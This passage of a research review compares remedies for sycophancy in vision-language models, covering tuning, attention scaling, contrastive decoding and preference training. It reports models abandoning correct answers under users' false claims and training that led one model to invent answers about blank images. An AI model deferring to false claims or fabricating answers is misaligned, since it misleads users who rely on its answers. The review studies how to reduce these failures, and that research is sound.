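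Supervised tuning was the only one of the three remedies that made the model more selective. Its 1,000 examples were about 0.15% of the tuning data, too few to change how reliable users are in the data as a whole. They may have worked because few other examples contained a user disputing an answer, so the new ones largely determined how the model behaved in that situation. This fits the earlier argument that ordinary tuning data do little to limit how much weight the model gives users' claims, but it doesn't prove that such data caused the deference. Li and colleagues also drew the training and test questions from the same collection and did not test other kinds.

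Pi and colleagues met the same trade-off with Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5. Their plain supervised tuning used examples in which the user says something misleading and the response sticks to the truth. Their alternative, Sycophantic Reflective Tuning, trains the model to write its answer in three stages:

1. It describes the image in words.
2. It reasons about whether the user's remark is misleading or corrective.
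3. It draws on both to give a final answer.

For the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote both kinds of user remark and the staged responses, about 30,000 examples in all. The table gives the results on 11 parts of MME, where the maximum score is 2,200:

| Model and version | Score on neutral questions | Flip rate | Correction rate | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B, original | 1,847 | 13.0% | 34.4% | 21.4 |
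| Plain tuning | 1,754 | 0.6% | 6.2% | 5.6 |
| Reflective tuning | 1,827 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 25.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, original | 1,442 | 19.3% | 41.7% | 22.4 |
| Plain tuning | 1,320 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| Reflective tuning | 1,406 | 6.6% | 25.2% | 18.6 |

LLaVA-1.5 flipped far less often here than on MM-SY, probably in part because the users in this test mostly voice tentative opinions. Plain tuning almost eliminated deference in both models, but it also made them reject most valid corrections. Pi and colleagues think that the models learned a shortcut of favouring their original response. But in most of their conversations, the user gives the opinion along with the question, so there is no earlier answer to repeat, and the models must also have learned to disregard the user's opinion. More data didn't fix this. Qwen2-VL's correction rate was 2.6% after plain tuning on 8,000 examples and still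 only 6.2% after 30,000.

Reflective tuning kept much more of the correction rate, although it made LLaVA-1.5 slightly less selective than it was before. When Pi and colleagues left out the reasoning stage and trained Qwen2-VL only to describe the image and conclude, the flip rate was lower still, at 1.6%, but the correction rate fell to 10.2%. Describing the image was therefore not enough to make the model selective. Prompting the untrained model to work through the stages raised its flip rate from 13.0% to 35.1%.

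Pi and colleagues present reflective tuning as a way to restore the model's confidence in images. Scores on neutral questions did not improve, which counts against a general gain in vision. The scores under pressure suggest that tuning may instead have changed how the model responds to suggestions. Before tuning, Qwen2-VL scored 2,025 when the user suggested the right answer and 1,261 when the user suggested the wrong one. After tuning, it scored 1,877 and 1,879. The total no longer depended on whether the suggestion was right, and both scores were higher than the score on neutral questions.

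A remark from the user may therefore prompt the tuned model to examine the picture more carefully, whatever the remark says. If so, the 28.9% correction rate includes errors that the model would have fixed after any remark, even a false one. A control in which the user only asks the model to check again would show how many. The extra reasoning also increased the time for 1,200 questions from 2 minutes 9 seconds to 7 minutes 39 seconds.

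### Turning up attention to the image

Another group of remedies aims to increase the image's influence on the model's answers. To find what retraining had changed inside LLaVA-1.5, Li and colleagues first trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict from the activations whether the model would defer. The classifiers reached an AUC of about 0.65 by layer 11 in the original, supervised and DPO versions. In later layers, the classifiers for the two retrained versions scored higher than those for the original, peaking at 0.745 and 0.754 at layer 31.

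These results suggest that retraining mainly changed the later layers. They don't show that deference originates there, because a classifier can predict an outcome from activations that don't cause it. Each classifier also predicted its own model's behaviour, and the original model nearly always deferred while the DPO version hardly ever did.

Attention changed in the same layers. For each layer, Li and colleagues divided the average attention to an image token by the average attention to a text token. This ratio was similar in the three versions up to about layer 15. After that, both retrained versions gave relatively more attention to the image, and the difference was larger after DPO.

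To test whether attention affects deference, they raised it directly in models that they had not retrained. A layer computes a raw score e for each token and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. For image tokens only, they replaced the score with

e′ = e + λ × |e|

where λ is a positive number chosen for each model. The table shows the effect of doing this in layers 16 to 32, before and after the change:

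| Model | Accuracy on the first question | Flip rate | Correction rate | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.7% and 88.3% | 94.6% and 64.4% | 98.6% and 67.0% | 4.0 and 2.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 71.9% and 71.5% | 38.3% and 34.3% | 25.6% and 24.5% | −12.7 and −9.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 78.0% and 69.7% | 68.8% and 59.6% | 71.4% and 62.0% | 2.6 and 2.4 |

LLaVA-1.5 deferred much less and answered neutral questions more accurately, as one would expect from stronger image evidence. But its willingness to accept corrections fell as much as its deference did. The effect on BLIP-2 was small. InstructBLIP deferred less even though it answered neutral questions less accurately, so better vision can't explain its improvement.

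Li and colleagues conclude that too little attention to the image in the later layers leads to sycophancy. Their intervention increases that attention, but it can't isolate the cause because the shares of attention must add up to 100%. If the image tokens receive 30% of a layer's attention and the text 70%, tripling the weight of the image tokens raises their share to about 56% and cuts the text's share to about 44%. The user's claim is part of the text, so strengthening the image also weakens the claim. A cleaner test would take the extra attention only from tokens outside the user's message.

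The effect of raising attention also depended on which layers were changed. Raising it in layers 1 to 16 cut LLaVA-1.5's flip rate to 27.8%, but accuracy on the first question fell to 26.8%, close to guessing among four options. At that accuracy, a low flip rate is weak evidence that the model deferred less.

### Subtracting the effect of a leading question

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, changed only how the model chooses its words. They took existing image benchmarks and added a false hint to each question, for instance "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't." Their method then works as follows:

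1. A language model rewrites the question without the hint.
2. The vision-language model processes the image with both versions of the question.
3. The method combines the two sets of scores for the next word, and the model answers from the result.

The combination is a form of contrastive decoding, which subtracts one set of predictions from another:

probability of the next word = softmax[(1 + α) × score with the neutral question − α × score with the leading question]

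The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The number α sets how strongly the method corrects for the hint and grows as the two sets of predictions diverge. A filter then removes words that were implausible under the model's original predictions. The last step multiplies every word's probability by the same factor, which depends on how emotional the question is. As written, this step has no effect because the factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

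The table shows accuracy on the hardest part of POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture:

| Model | Neutral question | False hint | False hint, step-by-step reasoning prompt | False hint, Zhao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 82.2% | 49.0% | 52.7% | 85.6% |
| CogVLM2 | 86.8% | 57.0% | 66.2% | 87.6% |
| InternVL-1.5 | 78.8% | 59.0% | 62.3% | 78.6% |
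| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 84.6% | 70.9% | 68.4% | 84.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 80.0% | 51.5% | 55.1% | 79.9% |

The method brought every model back to about its neutral accuracy, which is roughly what one would expect from deleting the hint and asking again (the special case α = 0). Subtracting the leading answer as well added at most about 3 points here. Recovery was less complete on RealworldQA, a multiple-choice test, where false hints cut CogVLM2's accuracy from 63.7% to 9.2% and the method raised it to only 47.7%.

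Some of the accuracy lost on POPE was not due to deference. Every hint was false, so a model that accepted them all would score near 0%. Qwen-VL scored 49.0%, and 98% of the answers it changed went from yes to no. In mPLUG-Owl2.1, 91% of the changes went from no to yes. Both results suggest a model that gives nearly the same answer to every question, which would score about 50% because about half the correct answers are yes. The RealworldQA hints named a specific wrong option, so CogVLM2's sharp drop in accuracy there is better evidence of deference.

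The formula also has a consequence that the tests couldn't reveal, because they contained no true hints. Suppose the neutral question gives log-odds of L for the true answer over the false one, and a false hint lowers them by w. The method then produces

(1 + α) × L − α × (L − w) = L + α × w

The hint now pushes the model away from whatever the user suggested. For a true hint the sign reverses, and the log-odds become L − α × w. If the model wrongly favours the false answer, with L = −1, and the user supplies the right one with a weight of 3, then at α = 1 the log-odds fall from −1 to −4. The user's correction therefore makes the model more certain of its mistake. If α is large enough, a user who agrees with a weakly held right answer could make the model drop it. The plausibility filter may prevent some of these reversals.

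Zhao and colleagues attribute sycophancy to models relying too much on language and too little on the image. Their results show that the models could answer most of the questions once the hint was removed, which is true of visual sycophancy by definition. The results don't show why the hint had so much influence, because subtracting that influence works equally well whether it came from ratings, supervised examples or pretraining.

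### Preference training aimed at vision

Preference training is a suspected cause of deference, but researchers have also used it to make models rely more on images. The results differ sharply with the choice of preference pairs. None of the experiments described below tested how models respond to a user's false claim.

The choice of pairs may partly explain why Hong and Quan's DPO trial, described earlier, left Qwen2.5-VL-7B inventing answers about almost every blank image. They picked the 3,087 training questions with their old rule, which counted honest refusals as fabrications.

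On the evaluation questions, that rule flagged 72.4% of this model's responses, and 46.9% of all responses were refusals or reports of a blank image. If the training questions had a similar mix, about 2,000 of the 3,087 rejected responses were honest, and DPO trained the model to stop giving them. The model's scores are compatible with this. Its own response to a blank image was about 4 times as probable per word fragment as a stock refusal before training, and about 55 times as probable afterwards.

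In a second trial, the preferred responses were successful chains of reasoning and the rejected ones were the model's original answers to the same questions. Overall accuracy fell from 72.1% to 61.4%. The model gained 24 points on complex reasoning, but its accuracy on yes/no questions about objects dropped from 85.4% to 46.3% because it became cautious about everything. The rate at which it asserted that an object was present in an unrelated picture also rose, from 15.1% to 49.2%.

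A developer can avoid some of this by pairing images instead of responses. Image-DPO, from *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, takes this approach. The question and answer y stay the same, and the model learns to give that answer a higher probability with the good image than with a corrupted one. In the earlier notation, a loss of this kind is

average of −ln σ( (1/β) × [ln(π(y | good image) / π₀(y | good image)) − ln(π(y | bad image) / π₀(y | bad image))] )

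This loss doesn't change if the answer becomes more probable by the same factor for both the original and the corrupted image, so memorising the wording doesn't help. The model has to make its answer depend more on the image, although it might do so merely by learning to recognise corruption. The method targets language priors, so even if it reduced the model's reliance on them, that wouldn't show that the model had become less deferential to users.

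There is better evidence that ordinary preference pairs can improve vision. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with supervised tuning, using models they built from Qwen2.5 language models and SigLIP2 image encoders. Both groups started from the same instruction-tuned model and trained on 20,000 examples, each with an image, a question, a better response and a worse one. The supervised group learned only from the better response.

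With one mid-sized encoder, DPO scored 4.2 percentage points higher than supervised tuning on reading text and charts and 2.4 points higher on other questions that depend heavily on vision. On questions that mostly test knowledge, the gain was only about 0.3 points. DPO with 3,000 examples scored higher than supervised tuning with 40,000 (60.4% against 59.5% on the combined benchmarks). Part of the advantage may come from the extra responses, since the DPO group had two for each question.

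Song and colleagues then detached the image encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. Encoders from DPO-trained models scored about 1.8 to 2 points higher than those from supervised models. DPO had therefore changed how the encoder represented images, as well as how the language model used them.

Preference training can thus strengthen the image evidence, the opposite of what one would expect if it simply taught models to ignore pictures and please users. But stronger image evidence does not always reduce deference. Suppose training raises the image evidence from 2 to 2.5 but also raises the weight on claims from 1.5 to 2.8. The log-odds after a false claim fall from +0.5 to −0.3, so the model now defers where it previously didn't.

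### Changing only the language model's instruction tuning

One study altered the training of the language model before it had received any images. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) modifies ordinary instruction tuning by placing a relevant passage in front of each target response. With i for the instruction, c for the passage and r for the response, the supervised loss given earlier becomes

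average of −ln π(r | i, c)

This loss leaves out the words of the passage, so the model learns to use the passage without having to memorise it. The researchers tuned three language models in each way on 29,000 examples, then attached an image encoder to each using the same procedure and image data. Any difference between the two finished models in a pair must therefore come from the text-only tuning.

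In the table, the first number in each cell is for standard tuning and the second for tuning with the passage:

| Language model | POPE, object questions (F1) | Invented objects in descriptions (lower is better) | LLaVA-Wild, penalising hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 84.7 and 85.5 | 9.3 and 7.3 | 53.4 and 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.3 and 87.7 | 9.1 and 8.6 | 55.7 and 74.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.9 and 88.8 | 8.5 and 7.2 | 60.1 and 78.5 |

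The gains on yes/no questions were under a point, while those in free descriptions were larger. The gains were largest with a scoring guide that the researchers had rewritten to punish hallucination, averaging 18.1 points on LLaVA-Wild compared with 8.8 with the original guide. The improvement also held up better late in long responses, where models tend to hallucinate more.

The study attributes the improvement to two changes in the language model. Tuning with passages made it rely less on what it had memorised and attend more to the supplied context while writing, whereas models with standard tuning attended more to their own earlier words. The language model also receives images as context, which would explain why a habit learned from text carried over to pictures. This is good evidence that supervised tuning on text can affect visual grounding without any change to the encoder, the image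 data or human ratings.

None of the four hallucination benchmarks includes pressure from a user, and the tuning could increase or reduce deference. In the text tests, it raised Llama 2's accuracy from 54.1% to 75.1% on questions about conflicting passages, which standard models often fail to use. A user's false claim is also part of the context, so a model that relies more on supplied text may also rely more on that claim.

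The tuning could reduce hallucination while increasing deference. In the banana example, suppose the image adds 3 to the log-odds of the correct answer, and the tuning lowers the expectation that bananas are yellow from 2 to 1 but raises the weight on user claims from 2 to 3. When the model is asked neutrally about a blue banana, its log-odds improve from +1 to +2. If the user calls that banana yellow, they stay at −1. If the user calls a yellow banana blue, they fall from +3 to +1, so the model is closer to giving way on an ordinary picture.

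### The remedies compared

Flip and correction rates in the table run from before the remedy to after it.

| Remedy | Cause targeted | Effect on deference | Effect on corrections | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, system prompt | Agreement | Flip rate 94.6% to 86.8% | 98.6% to 88.2% | An instruction to be confident changes little |
| Li and colleagues, supervised tuning | Agreement | 94.6% to 25.4% | 98.6% to 42.1% | A few examples can greatly change the response to a challenge, whatever first caused it |
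| Li and colleagues, DPO | Agreement | 94.6% to 5.4% | 98.6% to 1.7% | Preference training can remove deference that it did not cause, at the price of stubbornness |
| Pi and colleagues, plain tuning | Agreement | Qwen2-VL 13.0% to 0.6%; LLaVA-1.5 19.3% to 0.6% | 34.4% to 6.2%; 41.7% to 2.2% | The models learn to disregard the user |
| Pi and colleagues, reflective tuning | Agreement and weak use of the image | 13.0% to 3.5%; 19.3% to 6.6% | 34.4% to 28.9%; 41.7% to 25.2% | Reasoning about the claim preserves more corrections, perhaps through a second look at the image |
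| Li and colleagues, more attention to the image in later layers | Weak image evidence | LLaVA-1.5 94.6% to 64.4%; smaller falls in two other models | LLaVA-1.5 98.6% to 67.0% | Attention matters, but the test also weakens the claim |
| Zhao and colleagues, contrastive decoding | Influence of the leading question | Accuracy under false hints returns to about neutral on POPE, less fully elsewhere | Not tested; the formula predicts harm | The models could answer without the hint; the origin of its influence remains open |
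| Hong and Quan, DPO | Answering without the image | No user claims; invented answers on blank images 45.8% to 99.7% in the first trial | Not tested | Badly chosen pairs can worsen grounding |
| Song and colleagues, DPO | Weak vision | No user claims; better on vision-heavy questions than supervised tuning | Not tested | Preference training can strengthen image evidence |
| *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* | Reliance on memorised knowledge | No user claims; mostly less hallucination | Not tested | Text-only tuning affects how much a model relies on images |
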